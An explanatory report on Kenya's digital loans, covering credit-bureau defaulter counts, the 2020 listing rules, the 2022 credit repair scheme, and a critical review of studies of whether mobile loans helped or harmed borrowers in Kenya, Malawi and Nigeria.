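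Suppose Achieng borrows KSh 1,000 from lender A for a month at a fee of 7.5 percent. When it falls due, she borrows KSh 1,075 from lender B and repays A. A month later she borrows from A to repay B, and so on. She pays nothing from her own income, so the debt grows by 7.5 percent a month. After nine months she takes a loan of KSh 1,917 from B. A month later she owes KSh 2,061, but neither lender will lend her more than KSh 2,000, so she defaults.

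| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 5 | 5 |
| Repaid on time | 5 | 4 |
| Profit or loss | +KSh 511 | −KSh 1,511 |

A's records show Achieng as an excellent customer, but A's profit came from B's money. B's records also looked perfect until the last month. Her behavioural score at either lender would have risen with each repayment, even though she was no more able to repay than on the first day. If B had cut its limits earlier, A might have taken the loss instead.

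This example is an extreme case. Many people with two loans repay both from their earnings, so the 62 percent is not an estimate of how many take one loan to repay another. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe refinancing as one way Kenyans cope with digital debts, but it remains unknown how much of the lenders' repayment data comes from it.

MicroSave analysed lenders' records and found that 26.4 percent of borrowers had taken two consecutive loans within 30 days at some point between 2016 and 2018. It called this "a definite indicator of identity fraud". But the pattern is not definite evidence of fraud, because it also includes a trader who repays a 30-day loan after ten days and borrows again, or anyone who takes two seven-day loans in a month. Customers also borrowed often and repaid early to raise their limits.

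The records came from 14 providers, only three of them fintech companies, so they would have missed many loans from apps. Licensed lenders must now report mobile loans to the bureaus daily, so a lender could check whether each of a borrower's loans starts on the day another ends. MicroSave recommended that all lenders check the bureaus and add steps before approving another loan to a borrower who already has several. These steps might prevent some loans that borrowers have no hope of repaying, but a sudden refusal could cause the default that the lender feared.

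### How often lenders retrain

Computer scientists call it performative prediction when a lender's response to a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. For example, a model might mark a borrower as risky, leading the lender to give her a tiny limit. If she borrows elsewhere to make up the difference and defaults because of the extra debt, the prediction has helped cause the default. Drift is a broader term for any change over time that makes a model less accurate, including changes the lender did not cause, such as a drought or a new rival.

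Lenders mainly deal with both by retraining their models on newer data. M-Shwari's bank used three scorecards in the product's first 25 months. By 2025, one large bank updated its behavioural models monthly, while Moonshot did so less often.

Even monthly retraining uses old information. If a lender counts a loan as in default at 90 days past due, it takes 120 days to learn the result of a 30-day loan. A model retrained on 1 June can therefore use only loans paid out by 1 February. The lender could shorten the wait to 37 days by counting defaults at seven days past due, but it would treat many people who pay a little late as defaulters.

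Retraining can also make gaming worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviours, one of which predicted well but was easy to manipulate. The first version gave that behaviour a weight of 3.01. People gamed it, so retraining cut the weight to about zero. They then stopped gaming it, it looked useful again, and the next version restored the weight to 3.01. Each version fitted the latest data well but performed badly once people responded to it.

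The researchers chose those numbers to show how badly retraining can go. When they repeated the simulation with the gaming costs they had measured in Kenya, about four rounds of retraining brought the standard rule close to the robust one. Further retraining made the standard rule worse, slightly for income and more for intelligence, where it ended up less accurate than with no retraining.

Retraining does nothing for the riders whom the lender stopped lending to after 20 loans, because the new data contains no riders. If the lender kept approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, the data would include some riders. The lender could also use these borrowers' repayment to detect when the model was going wrong, because the score did not select them.

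## How many people were reported as defaulters, and for how much?

Published counts of Kenyans with a negative listing at a credit bureau range from 500,000 to 15 million. The range is wide because some figures count people while others count accounts or new listings, and many who repeated the figures did so without saying which. The better-supported counts range from two to four million people at various times from 2016 to 2022. Before 2020, nearly half of the listed debts were below KSh 1,000, then about ten US dollars.

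### From a missed payment to a listing

Under *The Banking (Credit Reference Bureau) Regulations* (2020), published by Kenya Law, a bank's loan becomes non-performing when principal or interest is 90 days overdue, and a microfinance bank's loan after 30 days. The lender must warn the customer at least 30 days before sending a negative record to a bureau and confirm within 30 days after sending it. The loan contract can shorten the warning period, and few phone borrowers read their contracts. Rules from 2013 had already required a month's warning, but MicroSave found in 2019 that most lenders did not give it.

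Warnings did not always work either. *Where Credit Is Due* (Mustafa, Wachira and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 32 low-income digital borrowers in Nairobi and Meru, 27 of whom had defaulted. Some thought "CRB" (credit reference bureau) meant the Central Bank or the criminal investigation department. One borrower, a designer, deleted every reminder as it arrived, believing this would keep the bureau away. Others defaulted because they had lost a phone and not replaced it, or because a relative who knew their PIN had borrowed in their name. Many understood what a listing meant only when another lender refused them.

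Lenders listed anyone who still owed any amount after 90 days as a defaulter. Suppose Achieng borrows KSh 1,000 on M-Shwari's 2015 terms, repays KSh 1,000 on time and forgets the KSh 75 fee. The bank renews the unpaid KSh 75 for another month and adds 7.5 percent, so she owes about KSh 81. If she never notices, the bank reports her as a defaulter over KSh 81, although she has repaid everything she borrowed.

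Banks listed unpaid account charges, including fees for ATM cards and for closing an account, as debts with credit reference bureaus, according to Business Daily's *Pain of Kenyans blacklisted for amounts as small as Sh100*. The Central Bank sent banks a memo warning them against this.

Lenders also made mistakes. Among 16.4 million digital loans from 2016 to 2018, MicroSave found 213,642 that lenders listed even though they did not qualify as non-performing, a number equal to about 8 percent of the non-performing loans in the data. Only 308 loans had the opposite error. Lenders also marked 191,765 loans as non-performing when the borrower owed nothing, and these probably overlap with the first group.

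### Where the 2.7 million and the 400,000 came from

The best-known figures, 2.7 million Kenyans listed as defaulters in three years and 400,000 of them for less than two dollars, appear on a background slide in the study by Mustafa and colleagues. The slide gives no source and does not limit either figure to digital loans. Wright, Wachira and colleagues (2017), summarising the same study, wrote that 2.7 million people were "already blacklisted", which changed a three-year total into the number blacklisted at that time. Nairobi News' *Number of Kenyans listed with CRB hits 3.2 million* later gave 2.7 million as the figure for 2017 alone.

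The 400,000 probably came from TransUnion. Business Daily reported that more than 400,000 Kenyans were listed for mobile loans with less than KSh 200 outstanding, then about two dollars. It also cited a TransUnion survey of 600,000 cases, in which 316,455 people owed less than KSh 100. If so, the 400,000 covers only mobile loans while the 2.7 million covers all kinds of loans, and the slide may have combined two separate counts.

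More than 100,000 of the people listed for small amounts were repaying larger debts at the time, such as car loans and mortgages. Someone keeping up with a mortgage can afford KSh 100, so most of them had probably forgotten the debt or never known about it. Other lenders could therefore learn very little from such a small listing about whether a person could repay.

The Standard's *Mobile loans crisis as 500,000 get blacklisted* reported the lowest count, also from TransUnion, of 500,000 people listed, up from 150,000 three years earlier. It may cover only mobile borrowers in TransUnion's own files, which would partly explain why it is lower than 2.7 million.

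### The 2.2 million with unpaid digital loans

MicroSave's figure has a much clearer basis. In the records of 14 lenders, it counted 2.2 million people who were more than 90 days late on at least one digital loan taken between 2016 and 2018. They made up 38 percent of digital borrowers in the data. The true number was higher, because the data left out most app lenders and all loans made before 2016.

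MicroSave also counted 838,840 people who owed less than ten dollars, or 38 percent of the 2.2 million borrowers. It reported the share as about half, but that is 49 percent of the borrowers in its breakdown by size of debt. The breakdown adds up to only 1.71 million, and it counts some borrowers twice because they had defaulted on more than one loan. The other half a million may have settled their debts but stayed listed, since a listing could remain on file for five years.

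If each of the 838,840 people reported as defaulters had one debt of about 8 dollars or less, together they owed at most 6.7 million dollars. The clearance certificate that many banks demanded cost 22 dollars, or 18.5 million dollars for the whole group.

The Creditinfo records that Gwer and colleagues analysed give a second breakdown. The table converts MicroSave's dollar bands at KSh 100 to the dollar.

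| Amount still owed (KSh) | MicroSave, 2016–2018 | Creditinfo, 2019 | Creditinfo, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or less | 12 percent | 42 percent | 20 percent |
| 201 to 1,000 | 37 percent | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 35 percent | 34 percent | 43 percent |
| Over 5,000 | 16 percent | 21 percent | 36 percent |

Before the rules changed in 2020, nearly half of the debts in both sources were below KSh 1,000 (49 and 45 percent), though the sources differed on how many were tiny. In Creditinfo's records, about four in ten listed loans had KSh 200 or less outstanding (42 percent in 2019 and 44 percent in 2020), but almost none had between KSh 201 and KSh 1,000. Lenders made many loans in that range, so ordinary defaults should have appeared there too.

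The lowest Creditinfo band starts at zero, so it probably includes debts that borrowers paid off after being listed, as well as forgotten fees. The "four in ten" figure therefore overstates how many people lenders reported for owing KSh 200 or less.

### Accounts, files and people

In February 2021, Business Daily used data from Metropol to report that the credit bureaus had blacklisted 14 million Kenyans. Business Today's *DEBUNKED* checked this with Sam Omukoko, who headed Metropol. He said the 14 million were accounts more than 90 days in arrears, belonging to about three million people, since the average borrower had five accounts. The three million estimate is right only if defaulters had defaulted on nearly all their accounts. If a typical defaulter had defaulted on three out of five, the 14 million accounts would belong to almost five million people.

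William Ruto, now Kenya's president, gave a larger number in a July 2022 election debate, saying that 15 million Kenyans were on the blacklist. The Standard rejected his claim. That September, Omukoko put the number at six million, according to Capital Business' *6 million Kenyans listed on CRB for default* (2022). But he also said that Metropol had 19 million people in its system and that 22 percent of them were in default, which is about 4.2 million.

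Two months later, the Central Bank independently put the number of people whom banks and microfinance banks had reported as defaulters on mobile loans at 4.2 million. The two counts cover different lenders and loan types, so their exact match is partly luck, but they make four million more credible than six million.

"Listed" can also mean only that a person has a file. When Omukoko said in 2023 that 24 million Kenyans were listed with the bureaus, he was almost certainly including everyone who had repaid on time.

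### The 2020 rules

In April 2020, new regulations barred lenders from reporting any debt of KSh 1,000 or less, and the Central Bank of Kenya ordered existing listings below that amount removed. The bank's *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework* (2022) called these "nuisance amounts" and said that some came from charges on closed accounts.

The floor probably applies to the whole debt, including fees. Two fees of 7.5 percent turn an unpaid loan of KSh 870 into a debt of KSh 1,005, which a lender can report. The floor would then protect people who borrowed up to about KSh 865.

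The ban on reports from unregulated lenders began in the same month. The Central Bank later said that the bureaus had also deleted the listings these lenders had already submitted. A person whose only listing came from a loan app therefore got a clean file, however much she owed.

The government also suspended new listings twice because of the pandemic. The first suspension protected borrowers who fell behind between April and September 2020, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Expiry of the Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information*. The second ran from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered loans below KSh 5 million, according to the bank's *Suspension of The Listing of Negative Credit Information for Borrowers*.

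### Why new listings fell

Creditinfo recorded 2,204,591 new listings of individuals in 2019 and 933,551 in 2023. Gwer and colleagues label these figures as borrowers in one table, but in another they divide almost identical totals by the number of new loans. Since one person can have several listings, it is safer to read the figures as listings rather than people. The last column below gives the estimated number of listings for debts above KSh 1,000, assuming that new listings had the same mix of balances as all listed loans that year.

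| Year | New listings | New loans (millions) | Listings per 100 loans | Listings above KSh 1,000 per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,204,591 | 37.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 2020 | 1,427,203 | 41.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 2021 | 955,303 | 68.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 1,136,649 | 67.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 933,551 | 62.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The listing rate fell by 74 percent, more than the 58 percent fall in the number of new listings, because the number of loans grew by 66 percent over the period. At the 2019 rate, lenders would have made about 3.65 million new listings in 2023.

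More frequent borrowing explains little of the fall in listings per loan. The average borrower took 4.9 loans in 2019 and 5.5 in 2023, while listings fell from 29 to 8 per 100 borrowers.

By the estimate in the last column, small debts account for a little over half of the fall, and the KSh 1,000 floor is the obvious reason. The floor cannot explain why the rate for larger debts also fell by more than 60 percent. Part of that fall comes from removing the unregulated lenders. Most of them had reported only bad loans, so the 2019 rate included those loans but left out most of their good ones.

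Lending may also have improved. MicroSave found that at banks working with phone companies, non-performing loans fell from 27 percent of digital loans in 2017 to 6 percent in 2018, before any of these rules. But some of the 2018 loans may not have had time to become 90 days late.

The same problem probably makes the 2023 count too low. One chart by Gwer and colleagues groups new listings by the year the lender paid out the loan, and their data end in December 2023. A default on a 30-day loan takes 120 days to show, so the count may miss most defaults on loans from the last third of the year. The rise in 2022 is also odd, because the government had suspended most new listings until September. Lenders may have reported a backlog once the suspension ended.

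The loans that lenders listed also became larger. In 2019, the average listed digital loan to an individual was KSh 5,375, compared with KSh 8,455 for loans in good standing. By 2023, listed loans averaged KSh 13,063 and loans in good standing KSh 4,439, so a listing was much more likely than before to mean that someone had failed to repay a substantial sum.

### The 2022 Credit Repair Framework

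In November 2022, the Central Bank of Kenya announced a scheme to repair the credit records of people whom banks, microfinance banks and mortgage companies had reported as defaulters on mobile loans of 30 days or less. The Central Bank expected the scheme to help more than 4.2 million borrowers, who owed about KSh 30 billion in total, or roughly KSh 7,100 each on average (*Credit Repair Framework*, 2022).

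The lender had to cancel at least half of the debt, change the borrower's record from non-performing to performing, and agree a plan for her to repay the rest by 31 May 2023. If she did not keep to the plan, the lender could report the loan as non-performing again when the scheme ended.

The scheme cost lenders less than the full discount, because the Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Circular No. 4 of 2022* (2022) limited it to loans that lenders had already written off or set aside money to cover in full. Any repayment was therefore a gain on their books.

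*Barely half of Kenyans utilised CBK's 50pc cut on defaulted loan* (Kajilwa, 2023) reports Omukoko's estimate that up to 40 percent of borrowers took part. If that share applies to all 4.2 million, at most about 1.7 million people benefited. Omukoko did not say how many of them finished paying. The Central Bank required every lender to report repayments monthly, so it should have better figures than one bureau's estimate.

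The scheme also left defaulted loans marked as performing in bureau files for up to six months. A model trained on those files would have treated some defaulters as good customers.

### Figures since 2023

Most newer figures measure something other than listings. In the 2024 FinAccess household survey, 16.6 percent of borrowers had defaulted, up from 10.7 percent in 2021, according to Capital Business' *One in six Kenyans default on loans, report* (2025). Many of them would not be listed, because they owed too little or their lender does not report to a bureau.

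President Ruto said in mid-2026 that the Hustler Fund, the government's phone lender, had helped about two million people leave the blacklist (Kamau 2026, *Ruto*). The fund does not report its own defaulters, and repaying it does not cancel a debt to a bank. Ruto presented the fund as part of a wider credit-repair plan, so his figure may include people who benefited from the banks' scheme.

New listings have probably risen since 2023, because licensed non-bank lenders, whose lending has grown fast, must now report to the bureaus. If they listed one in ten of the 6.74 million accounts they had at the end of 2025, they would add about 670,000 listings, compared with 933,551 from all lenders in 2023.

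### Does a listing shut people out of credit?

Gwer and colleagues argue that a negative record does not stop people from borrowing again, since about 70 percent of the people with such a record whom lenders checked later got a loan. The share hardly varied with the size of the unpaid debt, at 72 percent for people who owed KSh 200 or less and 71 percent for those who owed more than KSh 5,000. Lenders also checked 3.7 million people with a positive record, and only 54 percent of them later got a loan.

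A bad record cannot plausibly make lenders more willing to lend. The comparison comes out this way because the people lenders checked were not typical of either group. Suppose that 1,000 people with a listing and 1,000 without one all need a loan. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the two approval rates.

| | Listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Need a loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Apply, and a lender checks them | 300 | 900 |
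| Get a loan | 210 | 486 |
| Share of those checked | 70 percent | 54 percent |
| Share of those who needed a loan | 21 percent | 49 percent |

Here the listing does great harm, because most listed people expect to be refused and don't apply. The bureau's data would show only the 70 and 54 percent.

Other kinds of selection could also produce the gap. Customers with good records who keep borrowing from the same lender may never need a new check, so the people checked may include many who wanted larger bank loans, which are harder to get. Frequent borrowers have more chances to be listed and to get another loan afterwards. Gwer and colleagues also assumed that every check was part of a loan application, but lenders may check existing customers too.

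Business Daily reported that banks made listed customers pay the old debt and obtain a clearance certificate before considering them for a new loan. Someone who did this and then borrowed would count among the 70 percent, even though the listing had shut her out until she paid.

The Central Bank has tried to stop lenders from automatically refusing people because they are listed as defaulters. Since 2022, it has required every credit report to state that lenders should not refuse a loan on the score alone. A lender can still give a listing heavy weight if it can point to another reason for refusing.

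More than four million adults, or 14 percent, have been refused loans, according to the credit bureau Metropol (Mbogoh, 2025, *Over 4 million Kenyans denied mobile loans*). That figure does not separate people refused because they were listed as defaulters from those refused for low income or little credit history.

The 2020 floor allows a better test. The bureaus removed the listing of a person who owed KSh 950 but kept that of an otherwise similar person who owed KSh 1,050. If people just below the floor borrowed noticeably more over the next year than people just above it, the listing was probably the reason. The comparison would miss any effect at the lender that was owed the money, because that lender would still have its own record of the default. It would also need data from before the removal, which Creditinfo seems to have kept, since its 2019 figures still include the small debts.

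## Did digital loans leave borrowers better or worse off?

Most studies comparing borrowers with similar people who could not get a loan have found little or no benefit, and no such study has found that the loans did harm on average. Yet surveys found that about half of Kenya's digital borrowers had repaid late and that one in five had cut back on food to repay. Both findings can be true, mainly because the comparison studies followed people with small loans. Researchers know much less about people who borrow heavily or from several lenders.

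Comparing borrowers with everyone else would be misleading because lenders pick people they expect to repay, and people often ask for a loan when things are going badly. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where a cut-off or a lottery decided who could borrow.

### M-Shwari's secret cut-off

M-Shwari's bank gave each new customer a credit score and never told her what it was. Customers who scored above zero could borrow at once, and the rest got a limit of zero. Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, compared people on either side of this line. Someone who scored 1 was probably much like someone who scored 0, except that she could borrow. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The researchers estimated

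Y = α + βD + γ₁X + γ₂XD

where Y is an outcome, such as whether a household cut its spending, X is the score measured from the cut-off, and D is 1 for people above the cut-off and 0 for people below it. The γ terms fit a separate straight line on each side, and β is the gap between the two lines where they meet the cut-off.

The bank drew 6,000 people at random from customers who had opened accounts in early 2015 and had credit scores between −9 and 10. Interviewers reached 4,136 of them by phone more than a year and a half later. FSD Kenya paid for the study. The bank supplied scores and loan totals but withheld full loan histories because it worried the researchers could use them to build a better credit score than its own.

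In the survey, 34 percent of people above the cut-off reported an M-Shwari loan, against 21 percent of those below it, who could qualify later by saving. Borrowing was higher in the bank's records, possibly because some people didn't mention their loans to the interviewer. In those records, eligibility raised the share who had borrowed by 24 percentage points, from about 30 percent. The average loan was about KSh 480, and it added to people's other borrowing instead of replacing it.

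Almost 90 percent of the households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a death or a lost job. About 68 percent of affected households below the cut-off had cut some spending as a result, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower just above the cut-off. The loans seemed to help most with illnesses and deaths. Households above the cut-off were also about 6 percentage points more likely to spend money on education, which the researchers attribute to families borrowing for medicine instead of cutting school costs. They found no effect on savings, assets or total consumption.

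The estimated 6.3-point drop depends heavily on the fitted lines. On what appears to be the same measure, 63.3 percent of all households above the cut-off and 62.8 percent of those below it reduced spending after a shock, so the plain averages hardly differ. A 6.3-point drop at the cut-off is possible only if people with higher scores were more likely to reduce spending on at least one side of it. That is odd, because higher scores should go with steadier finances. The estimate may still be right, but it would be more convincing if the plain averages also showed a gap.

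The effect is also large for such small loans. If eligibility helped only the 24 in 100 people whom it led to borrow, it made them about 26 percentage points less likely to cut spending (6.3/0.24). Some of the benefit may have gone to customers who didn't borrow but felt able to spend because they knew they could get a loan.

### Hidden late fees in Malawi

Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, used the same design to study Kutchova, a loan that customers of the phone company Airtel Malawi take through its mobile-money service. They surveyed about 4,000 people who scored just above or below the cut-off. Eligibility raised the share who borrowed from almost zero to about 34 percent.

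People above the cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with their finances, from a base of 55 percent. The researchers found no clear effect on food security, savings or readiness for emergencies. That isn't surprising, because borrowers near the cut-off took only about 5.70 dollars in total over nine months, while a typical shock cost 26 dollars. Participants were also much better off than most Malawians, with more than 11 years of schooling on average.

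Airtel's loan records were more worrying, because they showed that Kutchova's late fees were much higher than the published ones. Kutchova charged 10 percent for a loan due in 15 days. Its published terms gave a late fee of 2.5 percent every 15 days, but the lender charged 12.5 percent on the due date and another 10 percent 15 days later. Someone who borrowed 1,000 kwacha and repaid after 31 days would have expected to owe 1,150 but owed 1,325. The researchers learned the true fee only from the loan records. Borrowers repaid 38 percent of loans in full and on time, and another 47 percent in full but late. The researchers calculated that the lender would have lost money if it had charged the late fee it published.

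Some late borrowers had enough in their mobile-money accounts to repay on time. When a loan fell due, the lender added the late fee before taking the debt from the customer's balance, so a customer who forgot to repay could be charged 12.5 percent extra for being minutes late.

The researchers also randomly chose some customers to hear a 15-minute recorded phone lesson about the loan's cost, due date and late fees. These customers knew more afterwards, and they were 4 percentage points more likely to take a loan than the comparison group, of whom 25 percent did. Many said they had learned that a Kutchova loan was cheaper than they had thought if they repaid on time. They repaid slightly more of their new loans on time, but because more of them borrowed, they were also 1.7 percentage points more likely to have defaulted on their latest loan, compared with a base of 14.9 percent. Clearer information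 may still be worth giving, but this trial suggests that it won't by itself reduce the number of people in default.

The University of California's digital credit research programme, funded by the Gates Foundation, paid for the study. Default had milder consequences for Malawian borrowers than for Kenyan ones, which matters for the result, because Airtel told the researchers that it had not reported any defaulter to a credit bureau.

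### A lottery for loans in Nigeria

Approving loans at random gives a cleaner comparison than a score cut-off because the analysis doesn't depend on fitted lines. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a Nigerian app lender. The lender randomly chose half of 46,937 new applicants to approve whatever their score, unless it suspected fraud, and put the other half through normal scoring. It also set approved applicants' first loan limit at random, between about 3 and 35 dollars. Loans cost 15 to 22 percent a month and had no late fee.

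About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants by phone. Among people the lender would normally have refused, automatic approval raised an index of well-being by 0.281 standard deviations. If well-being follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire. Automatic approval had no significant effect on income, spending, women's economic power or the ability to cope with shocks, and larger first loans did no more good than smaller ones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusions in the published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*.

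The result on shocks may be consistent with the M-Shwari study, although the two appear to conflict. Björkegren and colleagues report a standard error of 3.0 points for the M-Shwari estimate, so the true effect there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 12 points. The Nigerian estimate was close to zero but also uncertain, and it covered three months, compared with eighteen for M-Shwari.

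The gain in well-being is impressive, since it exceeds the average effect of cash-transfer programmes that gave people far more money, but there are three reasons for caution. First, applicants still owed 46 percent of the money they had borrowed when the interviewers called, so many had enjoyed the loan but not yet repaid it. Second, the lender had refused most of the comparison group, and the refusal itself may have lowered their spirits. Third, the 1,618 people surveyed were only 3.4 percent of applicants, and all of them had replied to a text message inviting them to take part. Borrowers who were avoiding their lender's messages might well not have replied, and 23 percent of the borrowers surveyed had already defaulted at least once.

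### Tala's rejected applicants in Kenya

The largest reported gains come from Kenya. From April 2018 the app lender Tala approved a small random share of the applicants its score had rejected. Of those approved, 23,946 came back for another loan, and the researchers could find a close match among refused applicants for 5,023 of them. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* compares these 5,023 borrowers with their matches.

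These borrowers took an average of 4.5 loans over 158 days. A typical loan was KSh 3,675 for 27 days at 15 percent, or about 200 percent a year. Compared with the refused applicants, they had 14.9 percent larger amounts in their text messages about money, had 8.2 percent higher M-Pesa balances and visited 9.4 percent more cities. They also reported 20.8 percent more income and were 23.5 percent more likely to have work.

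These figures are much weaker evidence than a lottery normally gives, because the lottery did not decide who stayed in the data. The researchers could see people's income and phone records only on days when they applied for a loan. Tala does not accept applications from people who still owe it money, so the main sample excludes anyone who defaulted and never repaid. Refused applicants appear only if they applied again, and the researchers left out any whom Tala had approved in the meantime.

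An invented example shows how this could produce an apparent gain even if the loans have no effect on income. Tala approves 1,000 people at random and refuses 1,000 similar people. Everyone earns KSh 30,000 a month until bad luck cuts the income of 300 people in each group to KSh 20,000.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| People whose income fell | 300 default and cannot reapply | 300 reapply |
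| People whose income held | 700 reapply | 300 reapply |
| Average income of those who reapply | KSh 30,000 | KSh 25,000 |

The data would show approved borrowers earning 20 percent more. The researchers matched people by credit score and compared each person with her own earlier record, but neither step removes this problem, because the bad luck came after the first application.

Two details suggest that something like this happened. The employment gap arose partly because refused applicants were less likely to have work when they reapplied than when they first applied. The researchers suggest that lack of credit may have caused this, but people who had just lost a job may also have been more likely to reapply. The size of the income gain is also hard to believe. Average income in the sample was KSh 28,490 a month, so a 20.8 percent rise is about KSh 5,900 a month, from loans of KSh 3,675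 that people had to repay with interest.

The amounts in text messages may also have grown because of the repayments themselves. The researchers removed Tala's own messages, but M-Pesa also texts customers to confirm each repayment. If a borrower had 100 texts about money averaging KSh 1,346, four confirmations of about KSh 4,200 each would raise her average by 8 percent, even if nothing else had changed.

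The researchers tried to account for the missing defaulters with data that the app collected every month, whether or not a person applied again. This gave them 10,155 matched pairs over an average of 235 days. Borrowers again had larger transactions, higher balances and more movement. This check could include defaulters who kept the app, but it leaves out anyone who deleted it, which a defaulter has good reason to do. It also has no data on income or work.

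The gains appeared larger for people without a credit bureau score, for business loans and for people who borrowed more in total. The pattern for total borrowing is hard to interpret because Tala lends more to people who repay. Tala designed and ran the experiment and supplied the data, while the researchers' universities paid for the study. According to Zawya, Tala and the researchers said they had committed to publishing the results regardless of the outcome.

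### Kenya's interest-rate cap

In September 2016 Kenya capped interest on bank loans at 14.5 percent a year. The price of KCB's phone loan fell from 6 percent a month to 1.1 percent. M-Shwari still charged 7.5 percent, because its bank had registered the charge as a "facilitation fee" rather than interest. In *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing*, Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026) studied almost 10,000 M-Shwari customers in the 46 days before and after the change. M-Shwari's bank gave them the data under a confidentiality agreement.

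On an average day before the cap, 1.8 percent of the customers had a loan. The cap raised this share by about a tenth because customers with low scores borrowed more. Other banks, now earning about 1 percent a month, had probably stopped lending to riskier people, as one lender told the researchers. Customers with high scores borrowed less from M-Shwari, probably because they could now get cheaper loans from other banks. M-Shwari raised its safest customers' limits, apparently to keep them. Riskier customers saved more, which was a way to earn a higher limit.

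The researchers then used a model to estimate how much borrowers gained or lost. It measures welfare as the average over borrowers of

W = ln(1 + e^u₁ + e^u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the value to the borrower of a loan from M-Shwari and from a rival bank, after the price, and the 1 stands for borrowing from neither. When a lender stops serving someone, its term drops out. If both loans have a value of 0, for instance, W is ln 3, or about 1.10. With one lender left it falls to ln 2, or 0.69, and with none to ln 1, which is 0.

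By this measure, the cap lowered average welfare slightly. Borrowers with low scores were considerably worse off because other banks no longer served them, while those with high scores gained a little from cheaper loans. When the researchers simulated a cap that also covered M-Shwari, both lenders dropped everyone with a low score, and those borrowers' welfare fell to zero.

That zero follows from how the model defines welfare, and it doesn't show how people would have fared without the loans. In the model, adding a lender can only raise W, so a refusal can never leave anyone better off. It also assumes that a loan is worth more to the borrower than its fee, and it leaves out any harm to her from a default or a credit bureau listing. The study is good evidence that a cap would shut risky borrowers out of bank loans. The M-Shwari cut-off study was an attempt to measure whether losing those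 loans would hurt them, and the gains it found from access were modest. Some borrowers could also have turned to app lenders such as Tala and Branch, which the cap did not cover.

### What borrowers say about repaying

CGAP, FSD Kenya and two government bodies surveyed more than 3,000 Kenyans by phone in 2017 and estimated that over 6 million people had taken a digital loan, according to CGAP's *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On*.

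| What borrowers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Used savings to repay a loan | over half |
| Repaid late at least once | about half |
| Cut food purchases to repay | 20 percent |
| Borrowed, mostly from family and friends, to repay | 16 percent |
| Owed money to more than one digital lender | 14 percent |
| Defaulted | about 13 percent |

If the survey is representative, about 1.2 million people had bought less food to repay a digital loan. The most common reasons for late payment were poor business and the loss of a main source of income.

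The true figures may be worse, because people tend to understate their debts. MicroSave found from lenders' records that 38 percent of digital borrowers were more than 90 days late, nearly three times the share who told interviewers they had defaulted. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The 2024 FinAccess survey's default rate of 16.6 percent is more recent but covers all borrowers, not only digital ones.

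CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution*, which includes a survey of 4,500 Tanzanians, reports that borrowers who had not understood their loan's costs or terms were more likely to pay late and default. In Tanzania, 31 percent of digital borrowers said they had defaulted. In both Kenya and Tanzania, fewer than 10 percent of borrowers had used a loan for medical needs. The loans may still help more families through illness than this figure suggests, because a household that borrows for food in the week it pays a hospital bill would report a loan for food.

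The evidence on betting is limited. Only 3 percent of Kenyan digital borrowers said they had borrowed to bet, although people may be unwilling to admit it. Digital borrowers were almost twice as likely as others to have tried betting by phone. But they were also younger and more often men living in towns, and young men in towns may bet more whether or not they borrow.

These surveys show how common distress was among borrowers, but not how much of it the loans caused. Hardship was common even without the loans. In the M-Shwari study, 41 percent of households missed meals after a shock and 22 percent sold belongings. These shares were almost the same on both sides of the cut-off. Björkegren and colleagues found some signs that loans helped Nigerians get through a shock without selling household goods. A borrower who spends a KSh 1,000 loan on food in a bad week and cuts KSh 1,075 from her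 food budget the next month to repay it would count among the 20 percent, but she may still have been right to borrow.

### How a good average can include serious harm

A study that reports only the average effect of digital loans can miss large losses among a few borrowers. Suppose that 90 of 100 borrowers each gain the equivalent of KSh 200 because a loan gets them through a hard week, and the other 10 default and each lose KSh 1,000 through late fees and being refused later loans. The group gains KSh 18,000 and loses KSh 10,000, so the average is a gain of KSh 80 per borrower.

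The studies were also too small to detect harm to a minority of borrowers. In the M-Shwari study, the estimated effect on cutting spending had a standard error of 3 percentage points, and estimates for other common yes-or-no outcomes, such as missing meals, should have a similar standard error. An effect would then have to be about 6 points to be statistically significant. Eligibility led about 24 in 100 people to borrow who otherwise would not have, so the loans would have had to make about a quarter of these extra borrowers miss meals for the study to detect it. If the loans made one in ten of them miss meals, the effect would be 2.4 points, which would probably not be statistically significant.

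Blumenstock, Park and Robinson reviewed the research and wrote that no study had found a statistically significant negative effect. This is correct, but it partly reflects the studies' limited ability to detect effects. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* (2024) reports the lack of average harm alongside descriptive evidence of debt stress, hidden prices and fraud, and notes that the average loan in half of the welfare studies was less than $3.

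The sums differ a great deal between studies. The Tala total is the average loan multiplied by the average number of loans.

| Lender | Average loan (US dollars) | Average total borrowed (US dollars) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | 4.80 | 40 | 18 months |
| Kutchova, Malawi | about 1.40 | 5.70 | 9 months |
| App lender, Nigeria | 15 (first loan) | 56 | 3 months |
| Tala, Kenya | 36 | about 164 | 5 months |

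Tala's borrowers had by far the most debt, and their study is the one that leaves out defaulters.

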